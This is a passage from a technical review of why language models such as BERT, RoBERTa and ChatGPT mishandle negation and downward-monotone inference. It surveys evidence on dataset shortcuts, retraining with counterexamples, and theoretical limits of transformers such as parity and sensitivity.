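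Correcting faulty labels could move ChatGPT's result on "few" from slightly below chance to slightly above it, and disputes over those labels are likely because "few" has no agreed cut-off. Label errors can't move the other three results above chance. For BERT's MED score to reach 50%, more than a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong, and every correction would have to turn a BERT error into a correct answer.

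Disputed labels matter more in tests whose items nobody filtered. Only 22% of MED's crowdsourced pairs passed its filter of three workers, about the share that would pass if each worker independently agreed 60% of the time (0.6³ = 0.216). Some pairs probably failed because they were unnatural, but ordinary readers evidently rejected many labels that the polarity rules imply. HELP had no such filter, so disputed labels may explain much of what reasoning models get wrong on it. An ambiguous phrase can account for a whole gap if it appears in every item, as "Is it not correct that...?" may have done for the Claude models.

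None of this explains BERT's answers to short downward sentences. "I have no pet squirrels" contains one negative word and nothing that readers interpret in different ways. People do make mistakes on sentences this simple, but the students in the camper experiment erred mostly by saying yes too often, so they still got most of the valid inferences right. A reader who gave the same answer every time would get at least 36.7% of MED's downward pairs right, because that is the share with the less common label. BERT got 22.8%, which is lower than a bias toward either answer could produce.

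## Explanation from shortcuts in the training data

BERT must have learned its backwards rule for downward inferences somewhere, and one possible source is its NLI training pairs. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The training pairs contain almost no downward inferences.
2. In the training pairs, a hypothesis that drops words from the premise, or replaces them with more general ones, nearly always follows from the premise.
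3. Fine-tuning rewards a model for using any cue that predicts the label, whether or not the cue has anything to do with logic.

If all three are true, a model will get both directions of the squirrel pair wrong. A surface cue like this, which lets a model predict the label without the reasoning the task requires, is called a shortcut.

### What the training pairs contain

Downward inferences are rare in MultiNLI, as the count of 77 showed, but negative words are common. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran a negation detector over several corpora and found negation in 22.6% of MultiNLI's sentences, the same share as in online book reviews. The figure for SNLI was only 1.2%, because its premises are photo captions, which seldom mention what is absent.

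They then read 100 pairs with negation from each data set and checked whether dropping the negation would change the label. Often it would not. One premise describes a man "with no shirt on" who is performing with a baton. It follows that he is doing something with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. The share of negations that a reader could ignore depended on the label:

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
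|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 38% | 78% |
| Neutral | 93% | 83% |
| Contradiction | 24% | 24% |

In MultiNLI, negation matters mostly in contradictions. This is probably because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, since the quickest way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Their simple classifier, given only the hypotheses, correctly labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. In SNLI, 58.4% of pairs with a negation are contradictions, according to *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019). Some phrases predict contradiction much more reliably. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations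 in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all in contradictions.

Workers could also write entailments easily by removing details from the premise. SNLI's instructions included an example of this, deriving "There are animals outdoors" from a sentence about two dogs running through a field. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses that use only the premise's words are entailments.

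McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MultiNLI training pairs that fit three versions of this cue and those that break it. The pairs counted in each row of the table include those counted in the rows below it.

| The hypothesis | An example that breaks the cue | Pairs that fit | Pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 | 261 |
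| Is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Is a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 exceptions may not reduce a model's reliance on the cue. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a separate cue, that a negation in the premise alone means contradiction. That cue doesn't help with the squirrel pair, because both sentences contain "no". Hossain and colleagues' sample suggests that matching negations are, if anything, a sign of entailment. In MultiNLI's entailment pairs, 26% of the negations lined up with a negated phrase in the other sentence, compared with 2% in contradictions.

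Only about 0.5% of the pairs in MultiNLI fit the cue perfectly. If BERT learned the cue from MultiNLI, it probably also learned from the many pairs whose sentences overlap only in part, which are not included in these counts.

### Whether models follow the cue

McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, tested five recurrent networks trained on MultiNLI on 88 pairs such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and "The Knights believed the story". The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. The networks got between 3% and 24% right, where guessing would get 50%. Most of their correct answers were on premises that contained a negative word, like "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When McCoy and Linzen removed those words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, so most of the correct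 answers had come from a shortcut based on negative words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen then built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test of 30,000 pairs in which every hypothesis reuses the premise's words but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. BERT and three older networks, trained on MultiNLI, answered "entailment" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on the valid pairs and mostly scored below 10% on the invalid ones. Online workers averaged only 76%, but they did about equally well on valid pairs (75%) and invalid ones (77%).

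BERT's results on MED are lopsided in the same way. HANS shows that models learn the cue, but it has no downward inferences like the one about squirrels, so it can't show that the cue causes the downward errors. MED's pairs with "or" are better evidence that it does, because BERT's errors on them fit a preference for hypotheses shorter than their premises and don't fit real upward inference.

Much larger models still showed signs of using the cue. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters, given 32 solved examples, rejected nearly all hypotheses that only rearranged the premise's words, but did worse when the hypothesis appeared word for word inside the premise. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 and the far smaller RoBERTa scored about the same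 on HANS after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Google's small Gemma 3 1B. Because half of the HANS examples are valid entailments, random guessing and always answering "entailment" would both score about 50%, so we can't tell from this score whether the model was guessing or using the shortcut.

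A related cue, word frequency, applies when words are replaced instead of deleted. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, so a model could use frequency as a rough guide to generality. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) tested four models from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families on premise-hypothesis pairs that differ in their verb phrases. The study split the pairs by whether frequency predicted the right answer and scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a valid pair above an invalid one (guessing scores 50).

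All four models scored 8 to 14 points lower when word frequency favored the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on inference data widened the gap, because nearly all the gains came on items where frequency helped. Llama 3 8B rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on those items, and from 61.7 to 62.5 on the others. However, in the fine-tuning data, the verbs in entailed hypotheses were almost six times as frequent as those in the premises. In MultiNLI the difference is about 5%, so BERT is less likely to have learned this cue from it than the one about dropped words.

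### Adding counterexamples

If a model learned a shortcut from its training data, training it on different data should remove the shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the MultiNLI training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy was 84.4%, up from 84.1%. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2020) found in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* that BERT could master small artificial sets of logic and monotonicity problems after a few minutes of extra fine-tuning, while keeping its scores on standard tests.

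A model can pass such a test by memorizing the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also left some types of sentence pair out of training and tested BERT on those. BERT handled sentences that open with words like "certainly" or "probably", but it got 0% on valid passives, such as inferring "The actor advised the lawyer" from "The lawyer was advised by the actor". The added training pairs had included only invalid passives, and BERT had apparently learned to reject all passives. Training on HELP had a similar side effect on sentences where two reversals cancel.

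Two later remedies target the cues more directly:

- Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite SNLI premises so that the same hypothesis would get a different label. "Nobody is" then goes with two labels equally often and predicts neither. A small network, ELECTRA-Small, went from getting both versions of a pair right 63.5% of the time to 81.0%, and its ordinary SNLI accuracy slipped from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same procedure produced the training pairs and the test pairs, so the gain may be smaller on other sentences.
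- *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts and then trains the model to rely on them less. On the invalid HANS pairs with the broadest kind of word overlap, BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, with a spread of 19 points between runs. Since guessing gives 50%, this may mean that BERT lost the wrong rule without learning the right one.

### A rule or a set of memorized patterns

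Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, tested whether models learn a rule or memorize patterns by controlling which combinations of quantifiers and wording changes the models saw in training. A program generated sentences using a set of eight quantifiers, four upward in both arguments ("some", "a few", "at least three", "more than three") and four downward in both ("no", "few", "at most three", "less than three"). It then made each premise more general or more specific in one of seven ways, such as swapping "dogs" and "animals", or adding or removing "small", "in the park" or "which ate dinner".

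The smallest training set paired one quantifier with all seven changes, and one change with all eight quantifiers. For example, a model might see "some" with every change, and every quantifier with the change between "dogs" and "animals". It would learn that "No animals ran" entails "No dogs ran", and that "Some small dogs ran" entails "Some dogs ran". It would then have to judge whether "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran".

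That training set covers 14 of the 56 combinations of quantifier and change, and the test covers the other 42. A model that had only memorized the 14 would have no basis for answering the test items, and a model that judged by length would be right about half the time. To answer every item correctly, a model has to learn that each quantifier has a direction and that the direction applies to every kind of change.

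BERT got about 75% right, while two kinds of recurrent network did no better than chance. When the training set also included one more upward and one more downward quantifier with all seven changes, BERT reached 100%. It sorted the remaining quantifiers correctly into upward and downward, although it had seen them with only one kind of change. This is good evidence for the shortcut explanation, because BERT could learn a quantifier's direction from a few well-chosen examples, which MultiNLI doesn't supply.

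But what BERT had learned depended on sentence structure. Yanaka and colleagues tested sentences with an adverb in front ("Slowly, several small dogs ran"), a short phrase in front ("Near the shore, several small dogs ran"), or the quantifier in the object ("Some tiger touched several small dogs"). None of these changes affects the inference, but every model's accuracy fell significantly, and it fell further the less the sentences resembled those in training. The researchers suspect that the models relied mainly on how the sentences began.

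BERT also failed to combine monotonicity directions when one quantifier was inside another's argument, as in "Several animals that chased several dogs ran". If a quantifier had appeared only in simple sentences during training, BERT did little better than chance on nested sentences containing it, and training examples with other nested quantifiers didn't help.

They also varied how deeply the clauses were nested. "Some dogs ran" has depth 1, "Some animals which chased some dogs ran" has depth 2, and each further clause adds one. Guessing scores 50%. These are BERT's scores at each depth, with and without MultiNLI in the training data:

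| Depth in the test | Trained on depths 1–2 | The same, plus MultiNLI | Trained on depths 1–3 | The same, plus MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 46.8% | 77.9% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 41.2% | 53.5% | 42.4% |

BERT partly generalized to sentences one level deeper than those it had trained on, but was at or near chance beyond that. When trained on depth 3 alone, it scored 100% at depth 3 but only about 50% on the simpler sentences at depths 1 and 2.

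The deepest sentences are a poor test of understanding, because people can't follow them either. One at depth 3 begins "Some elephant no rabbit which touched a few dogs hit rushed". The failures on "Slowly, several small dogs ran" and on depth-1 sentences are stronger evidence that the models lack understanding, since no reader would struggle with those.

Adding MultiNLI to the training data lowered BERT's score in all five comparisons at depths it had not seen. Scores varied by 4 to 20 points between runs, so any one of these drops could be chance, but the errors were the kind the shortcut would cause. Models trained with MultiNLI tended to reject valid inferences whose hypothesis contained a phrase missing from the premise.

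### Failures that added data did not fix

Yanaka and colleagues took the 68 problems still unsolved after training on HELP's 21,000 relevant examples as a sign that more data might not be enough. The 2020 results suggest instead that these problems went unsolved because HELP's sentences are structured differently from those in GLUE and FraCaS, and BERT generalizes poorly to new structures. HELP also made up less than a tenth of the combined training data, and the shortcut still worked on the rest.

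However, if every failure after retraining is blamed on the wrong kind of examples, no experiment could refute the shortcut explanation. A model that needs new examples of the same rule for every sentence structure also has a limitation that doesn't come from the data.

Hossain and colleagues ran a similar test on negation. They took 500 pairs each from RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI, added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and labelled the 4,500 resulting pairs by hand. Then they trained RoBERTa on each original data set, with and without 70% of the new pairs, and tested it on the rest:

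| Source of the pairs | Always giving the most common label | RoBERTa, original data | RoBERTa, plus new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 78.9% | 64.4% | 88.2% |
| SNLI | 56.5% | 52.0% | 75.3% |
| MultiNLI | 39.3% | 64.0% | 67.3% |

"An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation" suggests that transformers may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in MultiNLI's longer and more varied texts. The experiment is too small to support that, because it added only about 1,050 pairs to MultiNLI's 392,702, whereas McCoy and colleagues had added 30,000. Models did improve on RTE and SNLI, and RoBERTa gained 23 points on SNLI, which is even larger than MultiNLI. Those gains don't show that so few pairs are enough, because the labels in those two sets are lopsided and a model can gain a lot just by learning which label is common among sentences with "not".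 The MultiNLI pairs have more balanced labels, so this shortcut helps less there. Annotators also agreed least on the MultiNLI pairs, with a kappa of 0.72 compared with 0.81 for SNLI and 0.85 for RTE.

### Failures without NLI training

BERT's failures on fill-in-the-blank tests are a more serious problem for this explanation, because BERT makes them before it has seen any labelled pairs. GPT-3 also handled negation badly without fine-tuning on MultiNLI. The labelled pairs can therefore explain why BERT consistently gave reversed answers on downward-monotone items, but not why "not" had so little effect.

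Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trace the weakness to pretraining, where a model seldom sees that adding or removing a negation can make a text incoherent. They further trained BERT and RoBERTa on up to a million pairs of sentences from Wikipedia to predict whether the second sentence followed the first. They created the false continuations by adding a negation to the true ones or removing one from them. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images".

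On one set of fill-in-the-blank factual statements, the smaller version of RoBERTa originally gave the right answer 11.9% of the time. When the statements were negated, making that answer wrong, it still gave it 11.4% of the time. After the extra training, the second figure fell to 0.3%, while the first barely changed, at 11.3%. Rezaei and Blanco point out that a model can avoid the wrong word by answering at random, so the drop shows that the model now responds to negation but not that it processes its meaning correctly.

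Their results on harder tests were mixed. CondaQA asks questions about passages that contain a negation and about edited versions of the same passages. The smaller RoBERTa's accuracy on it rose from 48.2% to 57.3%, and the share of questions it got right in all four versions rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. On Hossain and colleagues' negated MultiNLI pairs, the smaller BERT rose from 63.5% to 65.0% and the larger RoBERTa stayed at 69.9%. On the negated RTE pairs, the smaller BERT rose by 22 points to 74.5%, still below the 78.9% it would get by always answering "no entailment".

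An earlier remedy works around the difficulty. In *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2024), a second model rewrites the negated sentence without the negation, for example turning "unpaid" into "free", and RoBERTa reads both versions. This raised the larger RoBERTa's accuracy on CondaQA from 64.9% to 67.1%. Among the corrected errors they examined, about a tenth of the rewrites had dropped the negated content, so some of the improvement came from incorrect paraphrases.

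## Explanation from the limits of transformers and of learning from text

Adding "not" to a sentence barely changed BERT's predictions even before it had been trained on labelled sentence pairs, so NLI training data cannot be the whole explanation. Some researchers look for the cause in the transformer architecture or in the attempt to learn meaning from text alone. Their arguments mostly concern unbounded cases, such as infinitely many objects or chains of negation of any length. The test items that models get wrong are often only about ten words long, so the arguments explain those errors only if they also apply at that length.

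### A proof that language models cannot learn "every"

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, set out to prove that no language model can learn what "every" means in formal semantics. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Entailment has to hold in every possible situation, and there are infinitely many of these, so a full grasp of it requires a grasp of "every" over infinite collections.
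2. A list such as "Object 1 is blue, object 2 is not blue" describes a situation. A model has learned "every" if it can tell, for a list of any length, whether the list fits the sentence "Every object is blue".
3. A model trains on lists up to some length. To give a longer list a probability, it multiplies the probabilities of the successive items.
4. These products shrink as the list grows. Wherever the cut-off between fitting and non-fitting lists lies, some fitting list eventually falls below it.
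5. The model therefore has not learned "every" for infinite lists, and there must also be some finite length at which its ability ends.

To extend the result to other words, Asher and colleagues use the Borel hierarchy, a classification from set theory. Applied to infinite lists, it sorts properties by how much of a list one has to read to find out whether the list has the property:

| Property of the list | Class | What a reader can settle |
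|---|---|---|
| The first three objects are blue | Δ⁰₁ | Three items settle the matter either way |
| Some object is blue | Σ⁰₁ | One blue object proves it, but no finite stretch can disprove it |
| Every object is blue | Π⁰₁ | One object of another colour disproves it, but no finite stretch can prove it |
| Infinitely many objects are blue | Π⁰₂ | No finite stretch settles it either way |

Under their assumptions, a model can learn only the kind of property in the top row. That kind includes "some" and "every". It also includes "no", because a single blue object disproves "No object is blue". They place the coherence of a conversation as far down as the bottom row.

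### Where the proof needs infinitely many objects

If a door has ten screws, "Every screw is tight" means the same as "Screw 1 is tight, and screw 2 is tight", and so on up to ten. A model that understands "and" can handle this. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that "every" and "some" reduce to combinations of simple sentences in a finite collection, so they have to use infinite lists to capture the full meaning of "every". Their conclusion about finite lists comes only at step 5, and the proof doesn't give the length at which a model fails, which could be ten objects or ten billion.

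One objection to step 4 is that it concerns the probability of the list itself, and any long text is improbable, whether or not the reader understands it. Someone who asks a model "Is everything blue?" cares about the probability of "yes" after the list, which need not fall as the list gets longer.

Asher and colleagues also give a version of the proof that omits step 4 and assumes that, before training, the model assigns equal probability to all hypotheses about longer lists. Such a learner cannot generalise about anything. After seeing a thousand blue objects, it would still assign equal probability to the next one being red or blue. This version of the proof doesn't apply to a learner that prefers simple rules, and Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their claims hold under other assumptions about learning. Transformers seem to prefer simple rules. Bhattamishra,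 Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that even transformers with random parameters tend to compute functions whose output seldom changes when one input changes.

The transformer architecture does not prevent models from evaluating "every" either. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) describes a transformer that checks whether a string consists only of ones. It uses one attention head to detect zeros and rejects the string if there are any. If each zero stands for an object that is not blue, the same network checks whether "Every object is blue" is true, for any number of objects.

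As support, Asher and colleagues fine-tuned the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, then gave them texts such as "My car is blue. My house is blue" and asked whether everything was blue. BERT was right on all five texts where the answer was yes and wrong on all five where it was no, although each text mentioned only two objects. RoBERTa was right on all nine "yes" texts but on only four of the 53 "no" texts. Those four mentioned two to four objects, and it was wrong on all 45 of the longer "no" texts.

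A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything would produce these scores. RoBERTa's decline with length fits the proof, but BERT's failures on two objects can hardly come from a limit that the proof derives from infinite lists. They also tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT in January 2023 and called the results anecdotal. In one case ChatGPT answered that everything on a shirt was blue, although the description gave no colour for fifteen of the hearts on it.

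The proof therefore predicts nothing about a ten-word test item such as the inference from "All parakeets have two wings" to "My parakeet has two wings." That inference involves one kind of bird and one individual, and the universal examples were among the easiest in GLUE's diagnostic set. The proof also applies equally to "every" and "no", so it can't explain why BERT handled ordinary upward inferences well but applied the downward rule backwards.

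### Repeated negation as a parity problem

Hahn points out that working out the combined effect of a chain of negations is the same task as computing the parity of a string of zeros and ones. If a sentence is preceded by a chain of phrases, each either "it is true that" or "it is not true that", the chain's effect depends only on whether the number of "not"s is odd or even, as with Sullivan's prefixes. The chain therefore corresponds to a string with a one for each phrase containing "not" and a zero for each of the others. If transformers can't compute parity, they can't cancel negations reliably.

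Hahn proved that a simplified transformer with "hard" attention, in which each head looks only at the position with the highest score, cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they draw the attention of all the heads. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. In a long enough string, at least one of the remaining symbols therefore has no effect on the output. But changing any symbol changes the parity, so the network must get some strings wrong.

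Hahn's result is weaker for real transformers, which use "soft" attention that averages over all positions. In a string of length n, changing one symbol moves the network's final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the network's predictions after odd and even strings become more alike as the strings get longer. The network could still give correct answers with little confidence. The result also assumes that every operation in the network is smooth. Layer normalisation, a standard operation, can break that assumption because it rescales each vector to a standard size, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

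Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a soft-attention transformer by hand that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. With layer normalisation, they could also make it as confident as they liked. So a transformer can compute parity, but training may not find the right parameters. Small changes to one parameter of their network greatly increased its errors, and they concluded that ordinary training could not reach such a solution.

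Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, showed that every transformer that computes parity on long inputs has this problem. Their explanation uses average sensitivity. For a given input, count the slots where a change would flip the answer, and then average that count over all possible inputs. These are the values for parity and for three other questions about the same slots:

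| Question | 2 slots | 10 slots | 50 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of "yes" slots odd? (parity) | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Are most of the slots "yes"? | 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Is every slot "yes"? | 1 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| Is the first slot "yes"? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin proved that if sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, as it does for parity, the right parameter settings are isolated, so that a tiny random change to them causes large errors on long enough inputs. These errors are about as large as those of a network that always gives the same undecided answer. Training moves the parameters in small steps and tends to settle where small changes do little harm, so it rarely reaches such settings. The theory does not predict this difficulty for "most" and "every".

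Hahn and Rofin then trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols. The networks that learned parity became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer, while those that learned the first symbol, the majority or the average did not. Training sometimes succeeded, with 39 successful runs at length 25. The theorem applies only to very long inputs and to networks that read in both directions, like BERT. They leave open whether networks that read from left to right, like GPT, face the same limits.

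*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, September 2026) settled how many layers a transformer needs to compute parity. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can grow only a little faster than the square root of the input length. Parity's sensitivity equals the length, so one layer is never enough. Two layers can be enough, although the known two-layer designs rely on unusual features, such as position codes that depend on the length of the whole input. The paper also gives a four-layer design that avoids these features and works for left-to-right models. The smaller BERT has twelve layers, which is more than enough depth for parity.

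### Two negations and fifty

Two slots give four cases: neither negated, only the left, only the right, or both. A network could memorise these, but with fifty slots there are 2⁵⁰ cases, over a quadrillion, so it needs a general method.

Counting negations is awkward with attention, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the share of slots that contain "not" rather than the number. With two slots, the possible shares are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the label is reversed only at 0.5. With fifty slots, there are 51 possible shares, 0.02 apart, and the correct answer switches at every step. For example, a share of 0.48 means an even number of negations and 0.50 an odd number. The later parts of the network have to turn each of these small differences into opposite answers.

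Real sentences resemble a version of the parity task that transformers learn easily. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols in which only four positions counted towards the parity. The transformers learned the task almost perfectly, even when some of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, memorised the training data and did poorly on new strings. A sentence with two negations among twenty words has the same low proportion of relevant symbols. But the four positions were always the same, whereas in a sentence the model must first work out which words are negations and what each of them applies to.

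The theory therefore can't account for errors on "not impossible". DeBERTa scored 8.9% on ScoNe's items where both negations apply, then 100% after training on the right examples, with no change to its architecture. The theory fits better with Sullivan's result that models trained on short chains of "it is not true that" made errors on longer ones, because a small departure from the exact solution matters more as the input grows. But those chains had at most six links, and a theorem about very long inputs doesn't show how models behave on chains that short.

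### Why written reasoning helps

A model that writes out its intermediate steps can turn one hard problem into many easy ones. For a chain with the slots "not", "not", "true", "not", the model reads one slot at a time and writes whether the count of negations so far is odd or even: odd, even, even, odd. Each step is a two-slot problem that depends only on the last word written and the next slot, so its sensitivity stays low however long the chain is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to work this way and found little of the fragility even at lengths around 300.

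Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the number of steps a hard-attention transformer must write to compute parity grows in proportion to the length of the input. They then trained transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols and let some of them skip steps. The models succeeded when they wrote at least about every third step. Writing filler dots helped much less, even when the dots far outnumbered the input symbols, so the benefit of writing steps comes mainly from the intermediate results, not from extra time to compute.

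Amiri and colleagues showed that, for any property a machine with fixed memory can check, a transformer with hard attention needs either no written reasoning steps or a number that grows with the length of the input. "Every" needs none, because one attention head can look for an exception, such as a zero when checking whether every symbol is a one. A chain of negations needs more steps as it gets longer.

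This explanation predicts that step-by-step prompts should help a lot with long chains and less with a single reversal. On MED, asking ChatGPT for written reasoning hardly changed its accuracy on the valid inferences, which is consistent with that prediction. But a model that applies the wrong rule at each step will also write out the wrong rule, so those results don't test the explanation.

### Whether text can fix the meaning of logical words

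According to the third argument, the failures come from the training text. A language model learns from which words occur together, and words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts. "Possible" and "impossible" both appear before "to navigate", and "all", "some" and "no" all appear before "parakeets". If similar contexts lead to similar representations, a model will treat these words as nearly interchangeable, and more text of the same kind won't help.

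This was a concern before transformers existed. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, noted that in logic the negation of "red" covers everything that isn't red, including numbers and squirrels. In a model based on word company, "not red" should stay close to the other colours. They proposed splitting each word's vector into a part for its domain, such as colour, and a part for its value, such as red. Negation would leave the domain d alone, reverse the value v and shrink it:

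(d, v) → (d, −μv), with μ between 0 and 1

Applying this negation rule twice gives (d, μ²v). If "good" has the value 1 and μ is 0.5, "not good" has −0.5 and "not not good" has 0.25. The smaller value suits "not unhappy", which is weaker than "happy", but "not impossible" means the same as "possible" and would need μ = 1. A rule that uses the same μ for all words therefore gets one of these two kinds of double negation wrong.

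They also showed that a leading type of neural network could not follow their rule. In a simplified version of that network, each word a had a vector v_a for its content and a matrix M_a for its effect on neighbouring words, and the network combined "not" with a like this:

content of "not a" = M_not v_a + M_a v_not

effect of "not a" = M_not + M_a

The top equation has to reverse and shrink part of v_a, so M_not can't be zero. But negation should leave a word's effect on its neighbours unchanged, which by the bottom equation requires M_not to be zero. The contradiction depends on combining words by plain addition that ignores grammar. Transformers don't combine words that way, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

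The premise about similar contexts is also weaker than it seems, because "possible" and "impossible" may have similar neighbours within a sentence but are followed by different text. A report that a mountain pass is impossible to cross will probably go on to describe people turning back. A model that predicts whole passages can learn from that difference. Rezaei and Blanco used this kind of signal when they trained BERT to detect that adding a negation had made the next sentence incoherent.

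Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved a formal version of this reply in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). Their ideal model has learned the exact probability of every text. They showed that one can work out from such a model which sentences entail which, if the people who wrote the text followed the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, such as being truthful and informative.

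The squirrel sentences show why that could work. After "I have no pet squirrels", the sentence "I have no happy pet squirrels" gives the reader nothing new. In the opposite order, the second sentence adds something, so informative writers should produce that order more often. If one sentence seldom appears right after another, the earlier sentence may therefore entail it. But contradictions should also be rare, because a truthful writer would never follow "I have no pet squirrels" with "I have a happy pet squirrel". People do occasionally repeat themselves, so a continuation that appears about as often as plain repetition is probably redundant, while one that never appears is probably false.

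The theorem assumes that writers are truthful and don't state what is already implied. Real people state the obvious when they explain something ("No pets are allowed, so no dogs"), and they write fiction, adverts and lies. The theorem also assumes a model that has learned the exact probability of every text, which no real model has. Some relevant sentences, such as those about not having a happy pet squirrel, are probably very rare. Even if a model's probabilities contain the information, the model may not use it when asked whether one sentence follows from another. The theorem does, however, refute the claim that text alone could never contain the meaning of logical words.

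### Finite examples and general rules

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, raise a different difficulty, from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has never added numbers of 57 or more. Their past sums fit both ordinary addition and "quus", an operation that gives the usual sum for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else, so nothing in their past use shows which of the two they meant by "plus". Similarly, a model's correct answers about lists of up to fifty objects fit both "every" and "every one of the first fifty".

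Kripke's problem doesn't contradict the theorem about ideal models, because it concerns what a finite sample can justify, while the theorem assumes complete knowledge of the probabilities. The problem applies to people too. Barman and colleagues answer that other speakers keep correcting a person's usage, whereas a model under test faces only a fixed set of questions. But developers also train chatbots on human corrections, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds.

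They tested ten models on tasks that require applying one rule many times. In one task, the prompt gave a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked the model to write out every step. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. An error rate of 2–3% per digit would produce both figures, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model stops applying the rule beyond some length. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps, so the model usually reached the right answer in some way other than the rule it had been given. A right answer to a question about "no" or "every" therefore doesn't prove that a model applied the relevant rule either.

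### Learning the rules of a small piece of English

Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, tested whether transformers can learn logical rules from labelled examples in small, precisely defined fragments of English. Each problem was a set of sentences that might or might not contradict one another. In one short example, every artist is a beekeeper, every beekeeper is a carpenter, no carpenter is a dentist, and some artist is a dentist, which can't all be true. The problems used "every", "some", "no" and "not" with arbitrary nouns, so knowledge of the world couldn't help, and a theorem prover supplied the labels.

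They trained RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra on 60,000 problems for each fragment, with 15 to 30 sentences in each problem. About half of the problems were contradictory, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on new problems of the same size, along with how hard the task is for any computer in the worst case:

| What the fragment adds to plain syllogisms | Difficulty in the worst case | Accuracy |
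|---|---|---|
| "Non-artist" | Solvable with very little memory | 76% |
| Verbs, as in "Every artist chases some beekeeper" | Solvable with very little memory | 93% |
| "Who is a dentist" | Solvable in polynomial time | 94% |
| "Who is a dentist" and "who is not a dentist" | No polynomial-time method known | 80% |
| Verbs and "non-artist" | Not solvable in polynomial time | 74% |

Accuracy does not fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as it would if a lack of computing power were the main problem. The three lowest scores are all on fragments that attach a negation to the noun or to the clause describing it. In "Every non-artist is a beekeeper", "artist" is inside two reversals, one from "every" and one from "non-", a structure that was also difficult for BERT. The fragments differ in other ways too, so this pattern is only suggestive.

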